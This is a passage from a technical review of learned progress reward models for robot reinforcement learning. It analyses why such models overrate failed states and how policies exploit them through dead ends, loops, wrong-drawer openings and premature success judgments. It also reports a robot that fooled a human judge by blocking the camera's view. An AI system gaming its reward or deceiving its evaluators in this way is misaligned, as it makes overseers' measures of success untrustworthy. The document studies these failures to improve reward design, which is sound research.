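These theorems on partial coverage concern finite sets of states and recordings that include the expert's actions. Video of a robot or a person contains less information, so the problem is probably harder for progress models than the theorems imply. Progress models also lack a safeguard from inverse reinforcement learning. The objective that Ho and Ermon start from subtracts the return of the best competing policy, so a reward scores badly if it gives a higher return for leaving the expert's path than for following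 it. A progress model's loss includes no such comparison, so the model can match every label in the demonstrations and still produce a reward under which the expert is far from optimal.

### Why the scores tend to be too high

The model is more likely to score failed states too high than too low, although ambiguity alone would allow either error. Demonstrations contain no failures, so no failed state has a low label, and the lowest labels belong to frames near the start. A gripper that has closed on air beside the handle looks much more like frame 4 of the drawer recording than frame 1, so the model is likely to score it near 0.333 even if the robot has achieved nothing useful. Some failures, such as entering the dead end of the maze, leave the agent worse off than it was at the start. A model whose scores cannot go below 0 can only score such a state too high.

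Alternatively, the network may predict something close to the average label when an image is very unlike those it was trained on. For labels that rise evenly from 0 to 1, this average is 0.5, which is 0.3 too high for a state with a true progress of 0.2 and 0.4 too low for one with a true progress of 0.9. An untrained policy rarely gets far into the task, so predictions on its rollouts would be too high on average.

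To test how much the missing low labels matter, Liu and colleagues removed the reversed pairs from TimeRewarder's training, so that the model predicted only forward distances between 0 and 1. Policies trained with the resulting reward did much worse on two tasks in which failed grasps are common (pushing a kettle with a stick and putting a ball in a basket). They attribute this to the model scoring failed grasps as partial success. The experiment supports this explanation only indirectly, because it measured how often the policies succeeded, not how the model scored failed grasps.

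#### Cues that accompany progress

A model may also rely on a spurious cue, such as arm position, that accompanies progress in the demonstrations but is not progress itself. Suppose the gripper and drawer in the ten-frame recording move back together by 5 cm per frame, from frame 4, when the drawer is closed, to frame 10, when it is 30 cm open. Over these frames, a model that uses only the gripper's distance from the cabinet can predict the labels as well as one that uses how far the drawer is open.

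The two models give different outputs as soon as the gripper slips off the handle. If it slips in frame 5 and the arm keeps moving back, the drawer stays 5 cm open. Once the gripper has travelled 30 cm, the model based on the gripper outputs 1 and the model based on the drawer outputs 0.444.

Varied demonstrations can remove some spurious cues. For example, if the cabinet stands in a different place in each recording, its position in the image no longer indicates how much time has passed. But an expert who pulls the drawer by its handle moves the gripper and the drawer together every time, so more such recordings do not separate the two motions.

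A failure can also look like a success. A camera above the arm might show almost the same picture whether the fingers hold the handle or have closed just in front of it. If the recordings include only the successful grip, training will set the score for both based on that grip.

#### Trends that continue past the data

A network can also extend a trend beyond the range of its training data. In the drawer example, the score based on the gripper rises by 1/9 for every 5 cm. If it is a linear function of distance, an empty gripper 45 cm from the cabinet scores 12/9, or 1.333, which is higher than the score for finishing the task.

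Some designs limit the size of this error. TimeRewarder's predicted distance always lies between −1 and 1, and the probability that Rank2Reward assigns to progress cannot exceed 1. But scores within these bounds can still be wrong. For example, all the right-and-down scores in the maze lie between 0 and 1.

The maze also shows why a model that ignores obstacles is likely to be too optimistic. The right-and-down score is accurate if the agent can move freely, but a wall can lengthen the remaining route and never shorten it. Something similar may happen in manipulation, where a gripper can be close to its target in the image and still have to move around an object to reach it.

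### Evidence from a maze and failed rollouts

Yang and colleagues observed errors of this kind in a two-dimensional maze with two walls. The agent moves continuously rather than from cell to cell, and has to get from the top left to the bottom right. They trained Rank2Reward's ranking model on 20 demonstrations and mapped its scores over the whole maze. The map has spuriously high scores in regions the expert did not visit, and they note that moving greedily toward higher scores does not necessarily lead to the goal.

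The model took the agent's exact coordinates as input, so its failure to generalise cannot come from camera angles or from objects that look alike. The map illustrates these errors in one simple environment and does not measure how often they occur in robot tasks.

Liu and colleagues compared TimeRewarder, Rank2Reward, PROGRESSOR and VIP on rollouts from two Meta-World robot tasks. VIP, which Ma and colleagues introduced in 2022, estimates a frame's progress toward a goal image. All four models used the same type of pretrained image network. For each task, Liu and colleagues selected one successful and one failed rollout and plotted the models' outputs over time.

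In the failed basketball rollout, the robot grasps the ball but never lifts it. In the failed window rollout, it makes an opening motion in mid-air without touching the handle. The table summarises how Liu and colleagues describe the curves for these failures.

| Model | Ball grasped but never lifted | Window-opening motion in mid-air |
|---|---|---|
| VIP | misses the partial progress | misled by the visual similarity |
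| PROGRESSOR | levels off at its maximum after the grasp | false peaks early in the rollout |
| Rank2Reward | gives partial credit and separates the failure from success | misled by the visual similarity |
| TimeRewarder | gives partial credit and separates the failure from success | rises only with meaningful interaction |

In the window rollout, the arm moves much as it does in a successful demonstration, but the window stays shut. The curves are what one would expect if a model relied on the arm's movement, but they do not prove that it did. A direct test would change one feature at a time, for example by showing the models the same arm movement with the window edited to open or stay closed.

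The basketball rollout is harder to judge because the grasp is a real step toward the goal. A score of about one half is reasonable for the grasp, but scoring it as high as the finished task is an error. Rank2Reward separated the failed grasp from success but wrongly gave credit for the motion in mid-air.

The people who hand-picked these two failures also developed the model that did best. The curves are also not directly comparable, because those for TimeRewarder and VIP show accumulated progress, while those for Rank2Reward and PROGRESSOR show the reward at each step. The examples are good evidence that such errors occur, but weak evidence of how often they occur or how the four models would rank on a random sample of failures.

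Liu and colleagues also examined the features that the networks compute for each image in the window task, reducing them to two dimensions with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which data vary most. In a variant of TimeRewarder, the features of the successful rollout followed a path toward the goal similar to that of the demonstrations, while those of the failed rollout left that path. VIP's features did not clearly separate the two rollouts. Liu and colleagues partly attribute this to VIP's reliance on a goal image, which they think becomes less informative when the current image is far from the goal. But the analysis used the same two rollouts as the window curves, so it is not independent evidence.

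### Valid routes with low scores

A progress model can also undervalue a good route that the expert never took. Suppose a policy opens the drawer in two strokes. It pulls the handle back by 15 cm, lets go, reaches forward and grips the side of the drawer close to the cabinet. The drawer is now half open, which corresponds to a progress of 0.667. The model based on the gripper's distance, which overestimated progress for the empty gripper, gives a score of only 0.333 here because the gripper is back where it was in frame 4. With a difference reward, the policy gets −0.333 for reaching forward, even though this method works and requires that step.

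VIP's curve for the basketball task may be a real example. It did not rise when the robot grasped the ball, even though the task requires that step.

Trying to rule out scores that are too high can make this problem worse. Lazzati and colleagues consider rewards that make the expert optimal whatever the unrecorded actions lead to. If the only data come from an expert who always takes the same action in the same state, every such reward must be at least as high for the expert's action as for any alternative in that state. For example, it could not be higher for hooking a finger over the top of the drawer than for gripping the handle. Lazzati and colleagues regard this as a serious limitation because it brings inverse reinforcement learning closer to behavioural cloning. They also prove that the restriction no longer applies to an alternative action if the algorithm knows where that action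 leads and the outcome differs from that of the expert's action.

Yang and colleagues say only that a progress model may overestimate unfamiliar states, and none of these arguments proves that it must. In the small maze, the model based on actual distance fits the demonstrations perfectly and makes no errors anywhere. A different network could give low scores to everything unfamiliar. Whether the average error is positive also depends on which states the policy visits. But there are usually far more states outside the demonstrations than in them, so even if the errors average zero, some scores will be too high, and a few of these can mislead the policy.

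## How does a policy exploit a reward that is too high in the wrong places?

Reinforcement learning tends to find the states that a reward model scores too high, even when the model's errors average zero over all states, because an overestimate raises the return as much as real progress does.

### Picking the highest score also picks errors

Suppose that 1,000 states all have a true progress of 0.5, and that the model's errors are independent and normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.1. The state with the highest score is the one with the largest positive error, and its score is too high by about 0.32 on average. The average overestimate is about 0.25 for the highest-scoring of 100 states and 0.15 for the highest-scoring of 10. The model is equally accurate in all three cases, so the overestimate grows only because the policy has more states to choose from.

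These errors can also make a better state score lower than a worse one. If we add a state with a true progress of 0.7, it is ahead of the others by twice the standard deviation of the errors, but it gets the highest score only about 12% of the time.

Real errors are not independent, because a network tends to make similar errors on similar images, so assuming independence exaggerates the problem in one respect. If the 1,000 states fall into ten groups and all the states in a group share one error, the highest score is too high by 0.15 on average, the same as for ten states with independent errors. If all 1,000 states share one error, the reward still ranks them correctly and the policy has nothing to exploit.

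In another respect it understates the problem. An exploring policy is unlikely to find a single overrated state, but it can easily enter a large overrated region, such as all the positions in which an empty gripper has moved back from a drawer. A policy that keeps moving gains little from independent errors, because their average over 100 states has a standard deviation of only 0.01. But a policy can also stay in one state with an error of 0.3 and collect that error 100 times.

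### A dead end that pays more than the goal

How much an agent gains by staying in an overrated state depends on the type of reward. Suppose there are two routes. On the first, predicted progress rises linearly from 0 to 1.0 in 20 steps, and the agent then stays at the goal. On the second, it rises to 0.9 in 5 steps, and the agent then stays in a dead end where the task is not done.

A level reward pays the predicted progress at every step, so the first 20 steps toward the goal give 0.05 + 0.10 + … + 1.0 = 10.5, and each later step gives 1. With a time limit of H steps, where H is at least 20, the return is

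10.5 + (H − 20) = H − 9.5.

The first five steps toward the dead end give 0.18 + 0.36 + … + 0.9 = 2.7, and each later step gives 0.9, for a return of

2.7 + 0.9(H − 5) = 0.9H − 1.8.

The two returns are equal at H = 77, and the dead end has the higher return when H is smaller. The table also shows the returns from a difference reward, which is nonzero only when predicted progress changes.

| Time limit | Level reward, goal | Level reward, dead end | Difference reward, goal | Difference reward, dead end |
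|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 steps | 10.5 | 16.2 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| 50 steps | 40.5 | 43.2 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| 77 steps | 67.5 | 67.5 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| 100 steps | 90.5 | 88.2 | 1.0 | 0.9 |

The model never scores the dead end above the goal, so testing whether it ranks finished tasks highest would not reveal the problem. In shorter rollouts, the dead end still earns more total reward because the agent reaches it 15 steps sooner, which outweighs receiving 0.1 less per step.

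A longer time limit may not be enough to correct a policy that has already learned to enter the dead end. If the agent must retrace its path, it needs 5 steps to return to the start and 20 more to reach the goal. Leaving the dead end then raises the return only if more than 127 steps remain. Ending the rollout at the goal makes the problem worse, because the successful route then earns only 10.5 in total, which is less than the dead end earns under any time limit long enough for the agent to reach the goal.

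Discounting has a similar effect to a short time limit. In a rollout that never ends, the goal gives a higher return than the dead end when γ is 0.99 (91.0 against 88.2), but a lower one when γ is 0.98 (41.5 against 43.2). The two returns are equal when γ is about 0.986.

### Difference rewards and loops

A difference reward removes the gain from waiting. Without discounting, the rewards telescope, meaning that the intermediate terms cancel as they do in potential-based shaping:

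(f₁ − f₀) + (f₂ − f₁) + … + (f_H − f_{H−1}) = f_H − f₀.

Only the final and initial progress remain. So if the agent has time to reach the goal, it earns more by ending in the dead end only if the model scores the dead end above the goal. An agent already in the dead end also gains 0.1 by leaving, since it loses 0.9 on the way back and then earns 1.0 by reaching the goal. But it may not discover this by trial and error, because it first has to lose nearly all its progress.

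Discounting weakens the protection. With γ = 0.98, the difference reward gives a discounted return of 0.831 for the goal and 0.865 for the dead end, because the rewards on the slower route arrive later. The two returns are equal at a discount factor of about 0.986. Liu and colleagues use γ = 0.99 with TimeRewarder, which gives 0.910 for the goal and 0.882 for the dead end. If a model scored this dead end at 0.95, the dead end would have the higher return even at γ = 0.99.

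Telescoping also prevents an agent from profiting by going in a loop, as the bicycle did in the reward-shaping example. *Variational Inverse Control with Events* (Fu, Singh and colleagues, 2018) repeats a textbook example in which a vacuum cleaner earns reward for picking up dirt, so it can endlessly dump the dirt on the floor and pick it up again. If the reward were instead the undiscounted change in how clean the floor is, each loop would earn nothing.

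This cancellation requires every state to have one fixed score, but TimeRewarder predicts a distance d for each pair of images. Its network joins the features of both images into one vector before predicting the distance, and this design doesn't force the rewards around a loop to add up to zero.

For example, suppose a robot opens a drawer in two pulls, from position A to B and from B to C, and a spring then shuts it in one step. The model could predict

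d(A, B) = 0.1, d(B, C) = 0.1 and d(C, A) = −0.15.

The robot earns 0.05 every three steps and ends up where it started. After 60 steps it has earned 1.0, as much as the progress reward for the whole task. These predictions can occur even if swapping the two images in any pair exactly flips the sign of the predicted distance. That symmetry only prevents the robot from gaining net reward by moving back and forth between two positions.

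Standing still could also earn reward. TimeRewarder trains on pairs of images at least one frame apart, so its training data includes identical pairs only if an expert pauses. If the model predicts 0.005 instead of 0 for two identical images, a robot that does nothing earns 1.0 in 200 steps. That error is only half the distance between neighbouring frames in a 100-frame demonstration.

These loops are predicted from the form of the model and are not observed failures. The training labels within one demonstration add up correctly, so a model that fits them perfectly has no such loops on the expert's path. Liu and colleagues write that loops and stalls receive lower or even negative rewards. Their success bonus also makes looping less attractive. If the largest progress reward in the first rollouts is 0.1, then the bonus is 1, and the robot in the example would need to loop for 120 steps to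 earn as much as one rollout that ends at the goal. But the bonus has no effect on a policy that has never succeeded.

When Liu and colleagues removed the success signal, no policy succeeded within 200,000 frames, although the agents had begun to complete part of the task by the end. The researchers cite the very short training as a reason. The result does not show whether the policies were still improving or had settled on behaviour that the model overrated.

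A policy can't gain reward by looping back to the same frame if the model gives each frame its own score and the reward is the change in score. Liu and colleagues tried two such designs, one that predicts progress from a single frame and one that measures it from the first frame of the rollout. Both produced worse policies than the pairwise model, which they attribute to the simpler designs capturing less about time. Preventing these loops may therefore make the reward less useful.

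### Why accuracy on the demonstrations is not enough

Researchers usually test a reward model on data they already have, whereas the harm from its errors depends on where the trained policy goes. If D(s) is the share of test data in state s and μ(s) is the share of time the policy spends there, then

average error for the policy = Σ D(s) × [μ(s)/D(s)] × error(s).

The ratio in brackets shows how much training magnifies each error. Suppose one test image in 1,000 shows an empty gripper pulled back from the cabinet, and the model scores it 0.9 instead of 0 but makes no other errors. The average error on the test is 0.0009. For a policy that spends half its time in that state, the average error is 0.45, which is 500 times as large. If the test data come only from experts, the state does not appear, and the measured error is zero whatever score the model gives that state.

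A policy optimised against a reward model with low prediction error can still have high regret, which is the amount by which its true return falls short of the best achievable return. *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a study of robots trained on visual reward models, cites this general result from Fluri and colleagues (2025).

A natural response is to keep the policy close to behaviour on which the reward is known to work. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, show what this can guarantee. They start from a base policy and a proxy, an imperfect reward that has a correlation of r with the true reward on the states and actions that the base policy visits. For a new policy, they prove that

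true gain ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain − √((1 − r²)χ²)].

Each gain is the improvement over the base policy, measured in standard deviations of that reward under the base policy. The term χ² measures how far the new policy's visits depart from those of the base policy:

χ² = Σ μ(s, a)² / μ_base(s, a) − 1.

Suppose r is 0.8 and the proxy gain is 1. If χ² is 1, the true gain is at least (1 − 0.6)/0.8, or 0.5. If χ² is 4, the lower bound is −0.25, so the new policy may be worse than the base policy. The penalty grows quickly when a policy concentrates on states and actions that the base policy rarely visits. If it spends half its time on one state-action pair that accounts for 0.1% of the base policy's visits, χ² is about 249, and the theorem guarantees an improvement only if the proxy gain exceeds 9.5 standard deviations. The theorem gives no guarantee for a policy that visits any state-action pair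 the base policy never visits.

That condition limits how useful the guarantee is for progress rewards. If the expert is the base policy, the correlation may be very high, but the guarantee then covers only policies that stay within the states the expert visited. Nearly every policy in training leaves those states. A policy trained by behavioural cloning would be a more practical base because it also visits some failed states, but the correlation must then hold on those states too, and demonstrations provide no labels for them.

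Laidlaw and colleagues tested penalties for departing from the base policy in five environments: traffic control, pandemic policy, insulin dosing, a language model and a small grid world. Without a penalty, training on the proxy reward made the policy worse than the base policy in all five. In traffic control, the proxy was average speed, and the automated cars blocked the motorway's on-ramps so that traffic on the main road moved faster. With a penalty based on χ² divergence, true reward was higher than the base policy's in every environment.

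It also matters how closeness to the base policy is measured. In the insulin simulator, a policy gave only slightly less insulin than the base policy, but these small differences built up until the patient's glucose was far outside the healthy range. Penalising differences in the states reached improved on the base policy there, but penalising differences in actions did not. The reported results use the penalty strength that worked best for each method, which a designer could not identify without measuring the true reward. Four of the five proxy rewards were hand-written, so the experiments are better evidence about flawed rewards in general than about errors in learned ones.

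### Policies that earned reward without doing the task

To show that a policy exploited its reward, an experiment has to measure both the learned reward and real success. A low success rate alone could also mean that the reward gave too little guidance. Some of the best-known evidence doesn't rule this out.

Fu and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish examples of a finished task from states visited by a random policy, and used its output as the reward. A simulated four-legged robot started 3 metres from its goal. In the two versions of the experiment, policies trained on the fixed classifier ended an average of 2.71 and 3.93 metres from the goal, the second being further away than the start. Policies trained on a true signal of whether the robot was at the goal ended an average of 1.61 and 1.01 metres away. If the policies exploited the classifier, that would explain the difference,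 but the paper does not report how the classifier scored the failed policies.

In *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering*, Singh, Yang and colleagues (2019) found a similar failure on a real robot arm. They gave the classifier 80 images of success for each of three tasks: pushing a mug onto a coaster, draping a cloth over a box and putting a book on a shelf. The policies trained on the fixed classifier failed all ten trials on every task. Singh and colleagues explain that such a policy can reach states that are unlike the training images and that the classifier wrongly labels as successes.

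Their results support this explanation indirectly. When they asked a person to label the states that the classifier scored highest, 25 labels raised success on the mug task from 0% to 60%, and 50 labels raised it to 100% on the cloth task. The book task stayed at 0% after 75 labels. Labelling high-scoring states also worked better than labelling the states on which the classifier was most uncertain, as we would expect if the main problem were states wrongly classified as successes. But in their simulated door-opening task, policies trained on a correct, sparse reward failed in all but one run, just like those trained on the fixed classifier. A policy can therefore fail because its reward guides it poorly, even if the reward never marks a failure as a success.

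In *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026) give more direct evidence because they plot both the reward and true success. They used a pretrained vision-language model to judge from camera images whether a simulated robot had fitted a nut onto a peg. The model often classified the task as complete too early, for example when the robot had only picked up the nut. Over five training runs, the reward from the model rose while true success stayed at zero. The policy exploited the model's errors, but the model had not learned its reward from demonstrations, so the result doesn't show how often progress models make such errors.

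Human judges can make the same kind of mistake. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) recounts an experiment in which a person watched a robot claw through a single camera and judged whether it was holding an object. The robot learned to place the claw between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be holding the object. The error came from the camera's position, and a reward model trained on the same view would have had the same difficulty.

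#### When success and exploitation rise together

A policy can also exploit a reward while getting better at the task. Luo and colleagues trained a simulated robot to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, with rewards from a frozen copy of Robometer, a general-purpose reward model for robot video. They counted a rollout as a wrong-drawer failure if the robot opened the upper drawer and did not complete the task. The starting policy succeeded in 17.2% of rollouts and had wrong-drawer failures in 14.1%. The table shows how many percentage points training added to each rate.

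| Reward used in training | Success | Wrong-drawer failures |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer's success probability | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| Robometer's progress score, with a cost per step | +5.7 | +11.1 |
| RoboReward-8B, a second reward model | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| The simulator's true completion signal | +13.9 | +1.6 |

The comparison with the true signal is strong evidence that the learned reward caused the increase, because the task, starting policy and training algorithm were the same. The progress score comes from Robometer's published training recipe, which also ends a rollout once the predicted probability of success exceeds 0.6. In a separate set of rollouts, 89% of wrong-drawer failures passed this success test, but only 73% of real successes did.

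The problem also appeared on a real robot arm. In 120 trials with policies trained on Robometer in simulation, the robot opened the wrong drawer 24.2% of the time, compared with 8.3% for the starting policy and 10.0% for policies trained on the true signal. The estimated gap between the two trained groups is 14.2 percentage points, but its size is quite uncertain (95% interval about 4 to 25). Success rose from 10.8% to 17.5%, so anyone who checked only the success rate would have concluded that training had worked.

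Luo and colleagues explain the joint rise with a formula for training that penalises departures from the starting policy. In its ideal form, such training changes the probability of each rollout according to

new probability ∝ old probability × e^(score/β),

where a larger β means weaker optimisation. Suppose successes score 0.7, wrong-drawer failures 0.6 and all other failures 0.2. With β = 0.4 and the starting rates above, success rises from 17.2% to about 36%, and wrong-drawer failures rise from 14.1% to about 23%. Both replace the other failures, which score much lower. Ranking success first is therefore not enough to prevent the error from spreading. With much stronger optimisation, at β = 0.05, success reaches 90% and wrong-drawer failures fall to 10%. But that only happens because these assumed scores put success clearly ahead.

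Robometer's scores barely separated successes from wrong-drawer failures. A randomly chosen success outscored a randomly chosen wrong-drawer failure 53.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The rate was 85.0% against failures of all kinds, because most of them made little progress and were easy to recognise.

Wrong-drawer failures increased even though the policies trained on Robometer stayed close to the starting policy. They ended about as far from it as policies trained on rewards that did not increase these failures. The starting policy already opened the wrong drawer in about one rollout in seven, so the policy could exploit the reward without learning a new behavior.

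Luo and colleagues also applied this explanation to a second task, in which the robot had to stack a particular cube on a block while another cube was nearby. They correctly predicted which of three arrangements of the cubes would lead to exploitation, using only the starting policy's rollouts. Training on Robometer raised the share of rollouts with the wrong cube on the block from 20% to 69% in that arrangement, and removed this failure in the other two.

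## Does updating the reward model on the policy's own attempts help?

A policy that exploits a reward model spends much of its time in states the model scores too highly, so its rollouts contain the failures that the demonstrations lack. Online refinement updates the reward model on these rollouts while the policy is still training. For example, if the policy keeps closing the gripper beside the drawer handle, images of the empty gripper soon make up much of the new data. Training the reward model on these images can lower their scores, which reduces the policy's reward for repeating the movement.

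The policy's rollouts have no progress labels. A person can label some of the frames, as Singh and colleagues did for their robot arm, but progress methods usually assume instead that a frame from a rollout deserves a lower score than a similar frame from an expert. This assumption is reasonable for an untrained policy, which nearly always fails, but less so as the policy improves.

### Lowering rollout scores to zero

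Lee and colleagues give every rollout frame a label of 0. They train their progress model f on the demonstrations, then alternate between training the policy and updating f. The updates minimise

E_expert[(f(s) − d)²] + E_policy[f(s)²],

where d is the goal-proximity label of an expert frame. If only the policy visits a state, the best prediction is 0, so the empty gripper eventually loses its score. If the state is equally common in the demonstrations and the rollouts, the best prediction is halfway between the two labels, at d/2.

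The method also penalises uncertainty. Lee and colleagues train five networks instead of one, an arrangement called an ensemble. The networks tend to agree on states like those in their training data and to disagree elsewhere, where no labels force them to agree. The reward is

r = f(s′) − f(s) − λU(s′),

where f is the average of the five predictions and U is their standard deviation. If the networks give a state scores of 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, then f is 0.7 and U is about 0.14.

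In tests on a task where a robot arm picks up a block, λ = 0.001 worked best. With that value, the penalty in the example is 0.00014 per step, while moving from frame 4 to frame 5 of the drawer demonstration gives a reward of 0.039. The penalty applies at every step, but the agent gains reward only when the predicted progress rises, so waiting in the uncertain state for 100 steps adds up to a penalty of 0.014. Even this total is small compared with the reward for real progress, unless the training code rescales the rewards.

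Tan, Adineera and Kim (2026), in *ProgAgent*, also pull rollout scores toward zero. ProgAgent learns several tasks in sequence and, like *PROGRESSOR*, predicts progress as a normal distribution. For rollout frames, training pulls this distribution toward a prior, a fixed distribution with a mean of 0 and a large standard deviation σ₀. If the model predicts a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, the loss is

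ln(σ₀/σ) + (σ² + μ²) / (2σ₀²) − ½.

Only the term μ²/(2σ₀²) depends on the predicted mean, μ. For a predicted mean of 0.9, the term is 0.405 when σ₀ is 1 and 10.1 when σ₀ is 0.2, so a wider prior pulls the mean down less. The complete loss adds this term, multiplied by a weight, to the usual loss on expert frames. Tan and colleagues list as a limitation that the weight must be tuned carefully for different sets of tasks.

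ProgAgent's reward is γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where the potential Φ is the predicted mean, so the width of the prediction does not directly affect the reward. Tan and colleagues write that this form guarantees the reward leaves the best policy unchanged. But Ng and colleagues' theorem, which would provide that guarantee, does not apply because ProgAgent trains its policy without a true reward. Φ also changes whenever the progress model is updated, while the original theorem assumes a fixed potential.

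### Lowering scores a little at a time

*PROGRESSOR* uses a gentler rule, called push-back. Training proceeds as follows:

1. Train the progress model on the demonstrations.
2. Run the policy and store the rollouts.
3. At regular intervals, update the model on expert frames with their usual labels.
4. In the same round, take recent rollout frames and train the model to predict 0.9 times its current estimate.
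5. Train the policy on the updated reward, and return to step 2.

For example, if the model scores the empty gripper at 0.9, the new target is 0.81. The algorithm treats this target as a constant while it updates the network. If every round reached its target, the score would be 0.73 after two rounds and 0.31 after ten. A round may move the prediction only part of the way to its target, so the decline can take longer. The expert frames in step 3 keep the scores on the demonstrations from falling too.

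The push-back update can unintentionally remove the reward's penalty for uncertainty about unfamiliar states. The entropy term in *PROGRESSOR*'s reward penalises wide distributions, but the update trains the model to predict a narrow one, with a standard deviation of 1/(g − i), where g − i is the number of frames between the initial and goal images.

Lower predicted progress does not always produce a lower reward. Suppose the model gives the empty gripper a mean of 0.9 and a standard deviation of 0.3, for a reward of 0.81. In a ten-frame clip, the push-back target has a lower mean of 0.81 but also a smaller standard deviation of 0.111, which gives a higher reward of 1.12. If each round reached its target, the reward would not fall below its original value until the sixth round. This result follows from the formulas, but the paper does not report it.

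### Adding a discriminator to a fixed ranking

In Rank2Reward, Yang and colleagues leave the progress model unchanged and train a separate discriminator on the rollouts. They start from an objective that rewards progress and penalises the policy for visiting different states from the expert:

E_π[ln p(s)] − α × KL(d_π, d_e).

In this formula, p(s) is the ranking model's probability that state s is further along than the start, and d_π(s) and d_e(s) describe how often the policy and the expert visit s. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is

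KL(d_π, d_e) = E_π[ln(d_π(s)/d_e(s))].

Both parts are averages over the policy's states, so they combine into

E_π[ln p(s) + α ln(d_e(s)/d_π(s))].

The expression in brackets can serve as a reward for each state. It requires the ratio of expert to policy visits, which is hard to calculate directly for camera images. A discriminator can estimate it. If D(s) is the probability that a state came from the expert and the discriminator trains on equal numbers of expert and policy states, its best output is d_e/(d_e + d_π). Therefore D/(1 − D) equals d_e/d_π, and the reward becomes

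r = ln p(s) + α ln(D(s)/(1 − D(s))).

Suppose α is 1 and the ranking model gives the empty gripper p = 0.9. Its ranking term is −0.105, higher than the −0.313 for an expert gripping the handle in frame 4 of the drawer demonstration. But if the discriminator gives the empty gripper D = 0.1 and the real grip D = 0.5, the complete reward is −2.30 for the empty gripper and −0.313 for the real grip. The real grip has the higher reward even though the ranking model still ranks the empty gripper above it.

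The objective also shows what Rank2Reward is aiming for. If the agent could visit states in any proportion it liked, the best choice would be

d(s) ∝ d_e(s) × p(s)^(1/α).

With α = 1 and the utilities used earlier, the agent would spend more time than the expert near the end of the task. Its ratio of time in frame 7 to frame 1 would be 1.9 times the expert's. It would avoid all states the expert never visits, including not only dead ends but also valid alternatives, such as opening the drawer in two strokes. A real discriminator rarely outputs exactly 0, so the penalty for such a route is large but finite.

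The derivation requires states from the current policy, but Yang and colleagues sample from a replay buffer, which also contains states from earlier policies. The discriminator therefore compares the expert with a mixture of past and present behaviour. The ranking term alone is never positive, but adding the discriminator term can make the reward positive. For example, with p = 0.95 and D = 0.8 the reward is 1.34 per step, so the policy can gain reward by waiting in such a state.

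### Do policies learn better with the updates?

The fairest test is to train the same method with and without updates, as Lee and colleagues did on the block-picking task. They varied the block's starting position and target more widely than in the demonstrations. The complete method succeeded in about 75% of attempts, but the agent failed when they trained the progress model only on the demonstrations. They report similar results on their other tasks. Skipping the initial training on demonstrations only slowed learning. These results are good evidence that their method needs the updates.

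But updating on rollouts was not enough by itself. A GAIL-style state-only discriminator also trains on rollouts, yet with it the policy succeeded in only 1.4% of attempts on the same task, so the progress labels also made a large difference.

There is less evidence that the uncertainty penalty matters. The table shows how much each addition improved on the state-only discriminator's average performance across four tasks, with five training runs per task. The table is correct only if Lee and colleagues measured every increase against that same baseline, as their description suggests.

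| Reward | Without penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Discriminator | baseline | +18.4% |
| Progress model, difference reward | +66.7% | +68.7% |
| Progress model, level reward | +25.8% | +26.4% |

Lee and colleagues say the penalty is especially important for a progress model, because a policy can easily exploit its fine-grained scores. But the penalty improves performance by only 2 points with the difference reward and 0.6 with the level reward, far less than with the discriminator. Even the discriminator's gain may come from averaging, since averaging several discriminators without the penalty raised performance by 19.6%. On the block-picking task, results were worse with λ set to zero, but they also varied a lot between training runs.

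The method did well against other methods that learn without expert actions. A four-legged robot trained with it reached its goal in 35% of attempts, compared with at most 7% for those methods, and an arm pushed a block to its target in more than 90%. The difference reward did poorly when a robot hand had to rotate a block. Replacing it with ln f(s) − ln(1 − f(s)) gave better results than either the state-only discriminator or GAIL, so at least part of this failure came from the form of the reward rather than from the progress model.

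#### Push-back on six simulated tasks

*PROGRESSOR* provides a second comparison with and without updates, on six Meta-World tasks: opening a door, opening a drawer, hammering, inserting a peg, picking up and placing an object, and reaching a position. For each task, the researchers collected 100 demonstrations from a scripted expert and trained policies for 1.5 million steps. They ran every experiment with five random seeds and did not use the benchmark's own reward for training.

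Updating the reward model on the policy's own attempts, called push-back, helped but was not always necessary. With push-back, the method beat the baselines on most tasks. On the drawer and hammer tasks, it reached higher returns than the baselines with only 10% of the training budget. Nearly all the baselines failed completely at opening the door and inserting the peg. Without push-back, the method did worse on various tasks, especially the door and the hammer, but still outperformed every baseline on the drawer and reaching tasks.

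The paper also argues that training on non-expert data is crucial, citing the failure of TCN, an older method that learns only from demonstrations, on all six tasks. This comparison is weaker evidence because TCN differs from *PROGRESSOR* in more than the updates. It also rewards similarity between learned image features instead of predicted progress. The version of *PROGRESSOR* without push-back also learns its reward only from demonstrations, yet it did well on two of the tasks.

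It is also unclear how much the choice of 0.9 matters. It gave the highest rewards of several decay factors compared in an ablation in the *PROGRESSOR* preprint, but the ablation used only the hammer task and a single random seed. The preprint describes a factor of 0 as training without push-back, although in its formula this would set every rollout target to 0, the strongest possible push-back. A factor of 1 would leave the predicted mean unchanged.

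#### Rank2Reward in simulation and on a robot arm

Yang and colleagues tested Rank2Reward on eight Meta-World tasks, with three random seeds and 1.5 million training steps. It did clearly better than the other methods at hammering, opening a drawer, pressing a button and assembling parts. It roughly matched the best baseline at closing a door and at reaching. ROT, a method that matches the agent's trajectory to the expert's, did noticeably better at pushing an object and opening a door.

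Yang and colleagues compared Rank2Reward with the ranking model without the discriminator. They plot the learning curves for this version but do not give its final returns or discuss it separately. Rank2Reward clearly outperformed this and other methods on the four best tasks, which suggests that the discriminator helped there. In the maze experiment, the discriminator learned during training to give low scores to regions that the ranking model had overrated, which is one way it could help.

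On a real robot arm, Yang and colleagues compared Rank2Reward only with GAIL. The table gives the results except for the drawer, which GAIL also failed to open.

| Task | Measure | Rank2Reward | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | Final distance from goal | 0.31 cm | 0.43 cm |
| Pushing | Final distance from goal | 0 cm | 1.26 cm |
| Pushing around an obstacle | Steps needed to learn | 4,391 | failed |
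| Sweeping | Objects left unswept | 0% | 60% |
| Drawing | Steps needed to learn | 79 | failed |

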